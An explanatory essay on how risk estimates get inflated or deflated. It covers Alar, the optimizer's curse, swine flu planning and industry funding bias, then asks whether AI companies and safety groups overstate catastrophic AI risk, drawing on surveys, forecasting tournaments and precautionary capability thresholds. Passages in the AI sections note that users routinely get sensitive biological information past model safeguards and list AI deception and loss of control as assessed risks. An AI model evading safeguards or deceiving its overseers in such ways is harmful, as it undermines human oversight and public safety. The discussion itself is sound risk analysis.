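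NRDC planned to repeat its message through so many news outlets that ordinary shoppers could not avoid it. *60 Minutes* presented the story in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Schools stopped serving apples, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States later that year.

Later assessments were much lower. The last column applies each risk to all 22 million children:

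| Source | Cancer risk for an exposed child | Implied cancers |
|---|---|---|
| NRDC | 1 in 4,200 | about 5,300 |
| EPA, first reply | 1 in 111,000 | about 200 |
| EPA, later analysis | 1 in 250,000 | about 90 |
| United Nations panel | Not dangerous to people | none |

NRDC's figure was very probably too high, since it was 26 times EPA's first estimate and 60 times its later one. In 1998, however, the public health scientists David Rall and Philip Landrigan defended the science behind the campaign. A federal court also rejected the apple growers' suit against CBS over its *60 Minutes* broadcast because the growers could not prove that the broadcast's statements were false, but this did not establish that the statements were true.

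NRDC clearly wanted attention, but that does not show that it inflated its estimate of 5,300 deaths from Alar. Finkel doubted that an estimate one-tenth as large would have calmed anyone, since the public might have found 530 deaths just as unacceptable.

### The highest of many estimates

A published estimate can also be too high without anyone wanting it to be. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that happened to err upwards. For the same reason, the highest of several risk estimates will tend to be too high.

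Suppose a chemical causes 10 cancers per million people, and three laboratories estimate its risk independently. Each is equally likely to arrive at 5, 10 or 15, so each is right on average. There are 27 equally likely sets of results:

| Highest of the three estimates | Number of sets |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 15 | 19 |

The highest estimate averages 13.3, a third above the truth. If ten laboratories made estimates, the highest would average 14.9, close to the maximum of 15. Real errors often have no fixed maximum. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the highest of three estimates averages 14.2, the highest of ten 17.7, and the highest of a hundred 22.5. For the same reason, the bias from EPA's reliance on the most sensitive strain of test animal grows as more tests are done.

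A similar effect occurs when an agency estimates the risks of many chemicals and regulates the one with the highest estimate. The effect is smaller if the true risks are far apart, because the most dangerous chemical will usually have the highest estimate. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised some of the simulated figures but kept this conclusion.

Their remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected before seeing it. Suppose chemicals of some type cause 10 cancers per million on average, with a standard deviation of 5 between chemicals, and that the errors in the estimates also have a standard deviation of 5. If the true risks and the errors both follow bell curves, an estimate of 30 should be adjusted to 20.

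The effect also works in reverse. The lowest of the three laboratories' estimates averages 6.7. If an environmental group always quotes the highest and a manufacturer always quotes the lowest, their figures will differ by a factor of two on average, even though all three laboratories are honest and unbiased.

### The UK's 65,000 swine flu deaths

On 16 July 2009 the British government gave planners a "reasonable worst case" of 65,000 deaths from swine flu. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine 2010), the official review of the response, reported 457 known deaths by 18 March 2010, so the worst case was about 142 times the known toll.

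Compounding conservatism accounts for some of the gap. Hine explained that each parameter in the scenario was a reasonable worst case by itself, but combining them made the scenario increasingly unlikely. Some of Hine's interviewees thought that planning on the most pessimistic value of every parameter made the scenario too improbable to be appropriate.

Many people misread the scenario as a government forecast of 65,000 deaths. England's chief medical officer had taken care to tell journalists that the figures were for planning and were not predictions, and some had reported this accurately. Hine thought the wording was partly responsible for the misunderstanding, because "reasonable worst case" suggests something fairly likely. People also took "planning assumptions" to mean what was likely to happen.

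The government could have published a forecast alongside the scenario once it had one. After the first wave, its modellers predicted the second wave very accurately, but officials never used those predictions in public.

The death toll does not show that the scenario was wrong, because an outcome with a 1% chance should fail to happen 99 times out of 100. The label "reasonable worst case" does not specify whether the chance was 1% or 1 in 10,000. The scientists also had little data in July. Many infections were too mild to be recorded, so nobody knew what share of infected people died. Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* points out that blood tests that could show how far the virus had spread were not available until September. It adds that swine flu was more serious than many people now believe.

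The response cost £1.2 billion, Williams (2010) reported in the magazine *Public Finance*. The scenario does not explain most of that cost, because more than half went on vaccine deals, drugs and equipment that the government had bought in anticipation of a flu pandemic. Hine judged the response proportionate and defended the vaccine purchases as insurance against a more dangerous virus.

Hine said the government risked blame either for failing to protect people or for "crying wolf" at taxpayers' expense. She thought that officials who lack information in an emergency tend to assume the worst and spend accordingly. She did not say that the scientists had inflated the figure, and combining worst-case assumptions would have produced a very high number even if they had not feared blame. She recommended that ministers choose openly between preparing for the worst case and preparing for the most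 likely one while watching for changes.

### Pressure in the other direction

Industry funding may push estimates of chemical risk down. In a 2005 review in *Environmental Health Perspectives*, Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes examined 115 animal studies on low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Of the 104 studies with government funding, 94 reported significant effects, compared with none of the 11 with industry funding.

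Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large. Experimental design may explain some of it, because many of the studies that found no effect used a strain of rat poorly suited to detecting a chemical that acts like oestrogen. A funder could therefore influence a result through the choice of animal, without anyone falsifying data.

The comparison does not show which group was closer to the truth. A statistically significant effect may be small or harmless, and university researchers have their own reasons to prefer positive results, which are easier to publish. Vom Saal was also a leading proponent of the view that low doses matter.

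Companies and patients also press regulators to accept more risk. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews. These reviews now have target completion times, and some critics worry that hasty reviews compromise safety. In October 1988 AIDS activists held a protest called Seize Control of the FDA, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster approval process for HIV drugs.

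Fear of blame can lead an agency to play down a product's risks once it has approved the product, because withdrawing it means admitting a mistake. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite the diabetes drug Avandia, which stayed on the American market after an FDA panel declined to recommend its withdrawal, against the advice of some of the agency's reviewers. Press reports had linked the drug to 83,000 extra heart attacks. Later evidence favoured the agency's position, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on Avandia after a re-examination of a large trial found no clear increase in heart attacks.

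Budget offices are another check on high estimates. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews federal rules. Zeckhauser and Sunstein wanted it to use cost-benefit analysis to stop overreactions, and Sunstein later ran it under President Obama. They thought the same analysis should also encourage precautions the public had not demanded. But the office mainly reviews rules that agencies propose, so it is better placed to catch an exaggerated risk than a risk that every agency has ignored.

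Different pressures can act on the same rule in quick succession. Three days before leaving office, the Clinton administration moved to cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The Bush administration suspended the change, then restored it after a public outcry. Businesses can also want risks to look large. According to Sunstein, European farmers appeal to precaution to keep out American competitors, who are more likely to grow genetically modified crops.

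### What a motive can show

A motive to overstate a risk is a reason to check an estimate, but it is not evidence that the estimate is wrong. Suppose that 20 of 100 chemicals are dangerous. A neutral agency warns about 18 of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, about 8 of the 80 harmless ones. A second agency makes the same assessments but benefits from alarm, so it changes half of its all-clears into warnings.

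| | Warnings | Share of warnings that are right | All-clears | Share of all-clears that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral agency | 26 | 69% | 74 | 2.7% |
| Agency that gains from alarm | 63 | 30% | 37 | 2.7% |

A warning from the second agency, which gains from alarm, is much weaker evidence than one from the first. It still raises the chance that a chemical is dangerous from 20% to 30%, so the agency's motive is no reason to conclude that the chemical is safe. The second agency's all-clears are as reliable as the first's, because the motive distorts only its warnings.

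This calculation is possible only because the example states how often the motive changes the result. In real disputes, people usually know that a motive exists but not how strongly it affects results. Comparisons such as the one for bisphenol A can show that results differ by funder across many studies, but not whether a particular study is wrong.

Often both sides have a motive, so pointing to one side's motive doesn't show which side is right. NRDC gained attention by warning about the danger of Alar, and Uniroyal made money selling it. Yet the tumour results that NRDC used came from Uniroyal's own study. The same caution applies to the charge that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to make the products look powerful.

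To find out whether a number is wrong, someone has to check how it was calculated. For Alar, this meant checking how much of the chemical children consumed and how strongly it caused tumours. The figure of 5,300 would have been just as wrong if a group with nothing to gain had published it.

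## Whether AI companies and safety organisations overstate catastrophic risk

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that can improve itself. The people building AI sincerely believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, he said, and this was "not a marketing stunt". His posts had 173 million views within three weeks, according to Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

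Several people still working at the companies agreed with him in public, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning systems far more intelligent than people. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an estimate of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, thought 10% was a reasonable estimate.

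Within a week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. He and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised outside evaluators the same access that employees have, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on these events. In July more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies had already called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*.

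The backlash came quickly. According to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, President Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage, and he posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". China called the companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. On social media, critics accused people who warned about AI of running a paid influence campaign.

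Critics say that talk of danger advertises AI companies' products, distracts from harms AI already causes, invites rules that shut out rivals, and brings money and status to safety organisations, which attract people who already believe in the danger. As with Alar, a motive to exaggerate does not show that an estimate is wrong, but each charge has implications that people can check against events.

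### Danger as advertising

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, explained in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* how warnings of catastrophe can help AI companies commercially. Investors may conclude that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Warnings are also an easy way to get attention, and they let a company present itself as the safe alternative to its rivals.

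If commercial interest explains the warnings, they should come mainly from people with something to sell. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried as those inside them. He cites Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton is a weak example, because he worked at Google until he began campaigning in 2023. Alexander also lists people who left AI companies to warn about the risks, but anyone who resigns over a danger will be worried about it. Surveys of researchers are a better test of his claim.

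The resignations are better evidence that the warnings are sincere. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions too. Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo wondered whether he and his colleagues would do so once Anthropic sold shares to the public.

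Companies can also lose revenue by acting on their warnings, if they shelve a finished model while rivals keep selling theirs. In March 2023, executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them kept to it, according to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). One would expect this if the call was for show, but also if each company feared that pausing alone would make it fall behind its rivals without making anyone safer.

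Other evidence fits poorly with the charge that the warnings are advertising. Lennard (2026) noted in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI shares fell during the September warnings. Share prices can fall for many reasons over a few days, and customers may react differently from shareholders, but a good advertisement should not frighten investors. Hubinger's statement that his employer had no plan was also poor publicity for a company that promotes itself as focused on safety.

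Amodei had been trying to sound less alarming, at least until September. In a January essay he criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, though he also wrote that real danger was considerably closer than in 2023. Coxon said many executives tone down their fears for the press. Companies have a similar reason to sound reassuring when reporting their own models' risks. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, so a company can evidently raise money without predicting disaster.

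### Distraction from present harms

Some critics think it hardly matters whether the executives are sincere. Lennard argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms that AI already causes. She found the timing of the warnings suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

Kayser-Bril, of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, compares the companies with the tobacco industry, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He thinks AI companies have found a better method in directing attention to harms that have not happened yet. His main example is the European Union's AI Act. In 2021 the European Commission's list of AI risks did not include the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry's warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary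 rules AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months after that, by his account, she pushed to water down much of the Act.

The order of events is suggestive but does not show that the extinction warning caused the change. Von der Leyen might have pushed for a weaker law anyway, for economic reasons. Kayser-Bril does not think the executives planned the strategy together, and says they more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

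If warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns, public concern about ordinary harms should have fallen after September 2026. In a poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported in October, about 80% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said this about protecting workers, and most also considered limiting environmental harm highly important. Data centres were a prominent issue in several election campaigns. The poll did not measure legislators' attention, and a single poll cannot show whether concern would have been higher without the warnings.

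The charge could be correct even if AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, because it concerns how people divide their attention. But one version of it does bear on the estimates. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball complains that journalists reported Hubinger's 10% without asking where it came from, because they assumed that people who build a technology must know best. He thinks the industry has been allowed to decide what people argue about. Hubinger gave no calculation for his figure, so nobody can check it step by step, as NRDC's critics could check its estimate for Alar.

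### Rules that shut out rivals

According to Alexander, the most popular explanation for the warnings is regulatory capture, in which some firms shape rules for their own benefit. If AI is too dangerous for most people to handle, governments may let only a few large companies build it. Ng accused companies that train large models of pushing governments to place heavy burdens on competitors, including developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

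A company with this aim would ask for rules that burden its rivals more than itself. The September proposals only partly fit that description. Large companies can most easily afford to host outside evaluators, and if every developer slowed down equally, the leaders would stay ahead. But a slowdown that applied only to the most advanced models would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI first and give the companies behind them time to catch up.

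Alexander's second argument is that the leaders held these views before they had companies to protect. In October 2013, when Amodei was not working in the technology industry, he took part in a debate about the dangers of superintelligence, the record of which runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI developers could be persuaded to cooperate on safety. The same year he hired a policy adviser, who suggested that OpenAI might avoid an arms race by forming a coalition of laboratories. According to the adviser, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money.

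This is strong evidence that Amodei's business did not create his fear. It is weaker evidence on whether his fear is proportionate to the risk, since an old and sincere belief can still be exaggerated. Ng thinks that people who have warned about AI in public feel obliged to stay consistent, and that attention and praise encourage them to become more alarmist over time.

Alexander also argues that a plot of this kind would be remarkably stupid. A company that tells the public its product may kill everyone invites the government to restrict that product, and a law strict enough to stop its rivals might stop the company too. After Coxon resigned, many lawmakers did call for regulation.

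Part of the AI industry was paying to resist regulation at the same time. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts attacking AI safety advocates and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.) All nine became more common immediately after Coxon's resignation. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts tied to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and political groups with industry connections, such as Leading the Future.

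Johnston searched for posts by keyword, so his analysis shows who was loudest but not that anyone coordinated the campaign. He also found critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. The money rules out the idea that AI companies and their investors all gain from alarm, but it does not refute the charge of regulatory capture, because a firm that invests in start-ups would oppose rules that favour large companies.

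### Money, status and self-selection

Safety organisations depend on donors who take the danger seriously, which gives them a reason to keep donors worried. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported this concern about AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of AI. The group has received some of its funding from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, replies in its *FAQ* that such work has been easy to fund, so the group has little need to please anyone. She adds that much of the money raised for the survey went to paying respondents, in order to reduce bias.

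Ng mentions a more direct interest, which is that someone who persuades lawmakers to regulate AI can then sell compliance services to AI companies. He accused a prominent supporter of a Californian AI safety bill of having this conflict of interest.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on who joins these organisations. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and so naturally take seriously the possibility that the change will be terrible. They say that giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment in the smaller AI safety community. They suspect a similar bias among expert forecasters, many of whom have links to effective altruism.

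If people who work on AI tend to overstate catastrophic risk, they should give higher estimates than outsiders, and in a 2022 forecasting tournament they did. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds. The gap could also mean that AI experts know something the forecasters don't. Narayanan and Kapoor favour the forecasters' estimates, because studies in other fields have found that trained forecasters do better than subject experts.

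Self-selection affects sceptics as well. People who think the danger is negligible rarely choose careers in AI safety, and people who think it is large may give up general forecasting, or refuse to build AI, in order to work on safety. Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 put the risk at 20% and the other 900 put it at 1%, so that the average is 2.9%. Half of the worried people go into AI safety, and so do nine of the others:

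| | Worried (20%) | Unworried (1%) | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who go into AI safety | 50 | 9 | 17.1% |
| Everyone else | 50 | 891 | 2.0% |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 2.9% |

Sorting has moved both groups' averages away from the overall average, the small group's by a factor of nearly six and the large group's by about a third. A safety organisation's average estimate is therefore a poor guide to what informed people in general think. The example doesn't show whether the 100 or the 900 are right about the risk.

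Both sides also have motives, as they did over Alar. Safety researchers gain status if the risk is high, while developers gain money and respect if it is low. Johnston, who sympathises with the safety advocates, agrees that many of their groups are well funded and deserve scepticism. But some safety advocates have published low estimates of particular risks.

### What AI researchers answer

Most AI researchers neither run a company nor work for a safety organisation, so surveying them tests several of these charges at once. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

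The version of the question about "future AI advances" in general went to 1,321 researchers, whose median answer was 5% and whose mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of these answers ran from 0% to 70%. A minority of very high estimates pulls the mean far above the median. The mean is the right summary for someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right, but someone who distrusts the highest answers will want a lower figure.

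| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% | – |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – |

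The third row is inconsistent with the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together, yet its median was twice as high. Different researchers answered the two versions, and the word "control" may have brought a vivid story to mind. The AI Impacts FAQ mentions an experiment in which wording had a far larger effect. People first read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that nobody seems to have repeated the result, and that a researcher who meant a tiny number would probably have written 0% or 1%, not 5%.

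Self-selection may also have affected the results, since only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. But the invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" and not risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The median was the same 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Campaigners are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, though the guesses of people who have hardly considered a subject are weak evidence about it.

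Even with a strong response bias, a substantial minority of researchers would be worried. Half of the respondents gave estimates of 5% or more. If researchers with such estimates were three times as likely to reply as their colleagues, the true share would still be a quarter. The biases that AI Impacts could measure were much smaller, and one of them lowered the survey's estimates, because researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely than average to reply and gave higher estimates when they did.

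The survey supports Alexander fairly well on affiliation. Researchers in industry and in universities both gave medians of at least 5%, which would be surprising if the concern were a sales pitch. However, the selection that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also affects universities, since academics also tend to enter the field because they think AI is important. The audience at a public event at Harvard was much more worried, with a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), partly because worried people are more likely to attend such an event.

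Some researchers objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because respondents had to assume for some questions that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. He told Scientific American that most respondents were probably not doing a careful risk analysis. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior researchers ignore such invitations, as she had.

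Alexander cites the survey's 2024 round, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance. The median seems to have doubled in a year, but one of the 2023 wordings had already produced a median of 10%, so some of the rise may be due to how the question was worded. More recently, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced models.

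Estimates can also become exaggerated when others repeat them. Headlines reported the survey's 5% as the chance that AI wipes out humanity, although respondents had also counted outcomes in which people survive but are left powerless. Similarly, Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes that figure in a list of extinction estimates that runs from under 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), though it warns that people define doom differently.

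The estimates near 10% are probably not independent of one another. Kauk asked 241 language models the survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. About a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing published figures. People read the same figures, so when Hubinger, Nanda and Hinton all named a number close to 10% in September, their agreement was weaker evidence than three separate calculations would be.

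### Eighteen risks above 10 percent

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 Delphi study of nearer dangers, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers in later rounds. The 272 participants considered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons. If governments and companies carried on as before, the panel thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical safety measures, the estimate for that risk fell to 12%, but all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

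The experts may not think a catastrophe is almost certain, even though eighteen independent risks of exactly 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote against combining the estimates this way, because they did not ask for the joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. The risks also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If all the catastrophes tended to happen together, the chance of at least one could be as low as about 22%.

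The expected number of risks that turn catastrophic is the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the risks are correlated. Eighteen risks above 10% and six above 5% add up to more than two, which makes the panel's estimates easier to check than estimates of extinction. If none of the 24 risks has caused a catastrophe by the end of 2030, the estimates will look too high, although this could also happen by luck if the risks are strongly correlated.

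The definition of catastrophe raises the figures too. An outcome counted if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Forecasters in earlier tournaments, who were asked about events that kill 800 million people, gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues say that some biases may have inflated their experts' answers. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, not a safety organisation, funded the study.

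The same concern exists outside the AI field. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports a survey of US national security professionals in which a majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

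### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all these probabilities of extinction, including the low ones. They argue that forecasters have only personal judgement to base them on. Nothing like extinction by AI has happened before, so forecasters have no past records to use, as car insurers do for accidents. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament, they found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

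A good record on other questions would be weak evidence that someone's estimates of catastrophic risk are accurate, because scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. Their forecasts differ on only 1% of events, and by less than one percentage point, so it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better under one common method, and about a trillion under another.

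They add that forecasters have reason to give high estimates. Under some scoring rules, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so an uncertain forecaster does best by going above the middle of the plausible range. They explain in a footnote that the best answer under such rules is the mean of the forecaster's uncertain estimates, though the median may be closer to what people usually mean by a belief. Reporting the mean does not make the answer an overestimate, because the mean should be higher than the median for a skewed risk. It is also what Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted regulators to use.

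Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument does not depend on the risk estimates being too high. They think a government must justify restrictions on people's freedom to the public, and that it cannot do so with a guess. Restrictions on open-weight models, for example, would burden people who benefit from those models. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials understand the estimates. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which they consider about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk.

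The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, made by a reader of their essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, they cannot be confident that restrictions would increase it. A policy should also do reasonably well if the risk turns out to be high. They say they left out reasons why forecasts might be too low because the people who want restrictions should carry the burden of proof. That is a view about who should have to justify a policy, not a reason to think the risk is small. Grace argues that every policy, including doing nothing, relies on some guess about the future. She thinks the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official has to decide, though she would treat them only as rough estimates that call for closer study.

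Officials often don't need a precise probability if they can work out how high it would have to be to justify a measure. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by a tenth, with each life again valued at $10 million. The disaster would cost $10 trillion, so the rule is worth adopting if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. Someone who puts that chance at 3% would adopt the rule, and someone who puts it at 0.38% would not. If the rule cost $1 billion, the break-even chance would be 0.1%, and both would adopt it.

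## Cautious assumptions inside AI risk assessments

Before releasing a model, AI companies test what it can do and compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their safety policy requires stronger safeguards. They usually don't estimate the chance that the model will contribute to a disaster. Murray and colleagues, who built the ransomware estimate, object that this practice never measures risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

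A company can make cautious assumptions at four points in a risk assessment. It may treat a threshold as crossed because it can't rule that out. It may test the model without safeguards and make every effort to draw out the model's abilities. It may take high test scores as a sign that the model would help a real attacker, and it may assume that the attacker already has everything else an attack requires.

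These choices compound as EPA's did if somebody turns them into numbers and multiplies the numbers, as Murray and colleagues do. When they lead only to a yes-or-no decision, they cannot compound this way, and together they can at worst make a company add safeguards that a model doesn't need.

### Thresholds that nobody can rule out

It is easier to show that a model can do something dangerous than to show that it can't. A model may fail a test only because the testers prompted it poorly. Weaker tests make it harder to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. For example, a trial with ten participants that finds no benefit from AI is still compatible with a large benefit. Likewise, EPA's upper confidence limit on cancer potency was positive even for chemicals whose data showed no effect.

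Suppose the evidence leaves a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Adding safeguards may be sensible, for the same reason Talbot Page gave for restricting substances that are probably harmless. But if an analyst then estimates the yearly risk as though the model had certainly crossed the threshold, and models below the threshold add no risk, the estimate will be five times too high.

### The precautionary decisions of 2025

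In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which included stronger protection against theft of the model and filters against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to give significant help with such weapons to people with only a basic technical background. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but that it could not clearly rule this out, which it had been able to do for earlier models.

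*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) recounts that part of the evidence came from trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the uplift was 2.53-fold with Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time without the ASL-3 safeguards. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, some with 8 to 10 participants. With so few people, one or two unusually good plans can change the ratio a lot.

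In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The company's policy defined that level as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was acting as a precaution.

Both decisions applied a safety margin and did not establish that the model was dangerous, so it is a mistake to cite them as proof that AI can already help novices build weapons.

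### Testing without safeguards

Developers often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which they have not trained to refuse dangerous requests. They do this because users may find ways around the safeguards after release, and a company would rather learn beforehand what those users could get from the model. In 2024 Anthropic ran a trial with 30 experts that included such a version of Claude 3, and found no significant uplift.

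How much a risk estimate exaggerates the danger by ignoring safeguards depends on how well the safeguards work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from ordinary models despite the safeguards. If that is typical, ignoring safeguards changes the estimate only slightly. If safeguards stopped nine attackers out of ten, ignoring them would make the estimate ten times too high.

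Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the model's abilities. They left out a factor for the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards, because determined attackers could still do so with most models. They expect this factor to matter more as safeguards improve.

### Novices with and without AI

By early 2025, models scored very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. These tests did not show whether a novice could use that knowledge.

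Zhang and colleagues tested how much AI helps novices with biology work done on a computer. They gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. The other 47, who had a technical background, each worked under one of these conditions. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

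The AI models often did better alone than novices did with their help. A company that tests only the model therefore assumes that users can draw on its full ability, which these novices often could not do.

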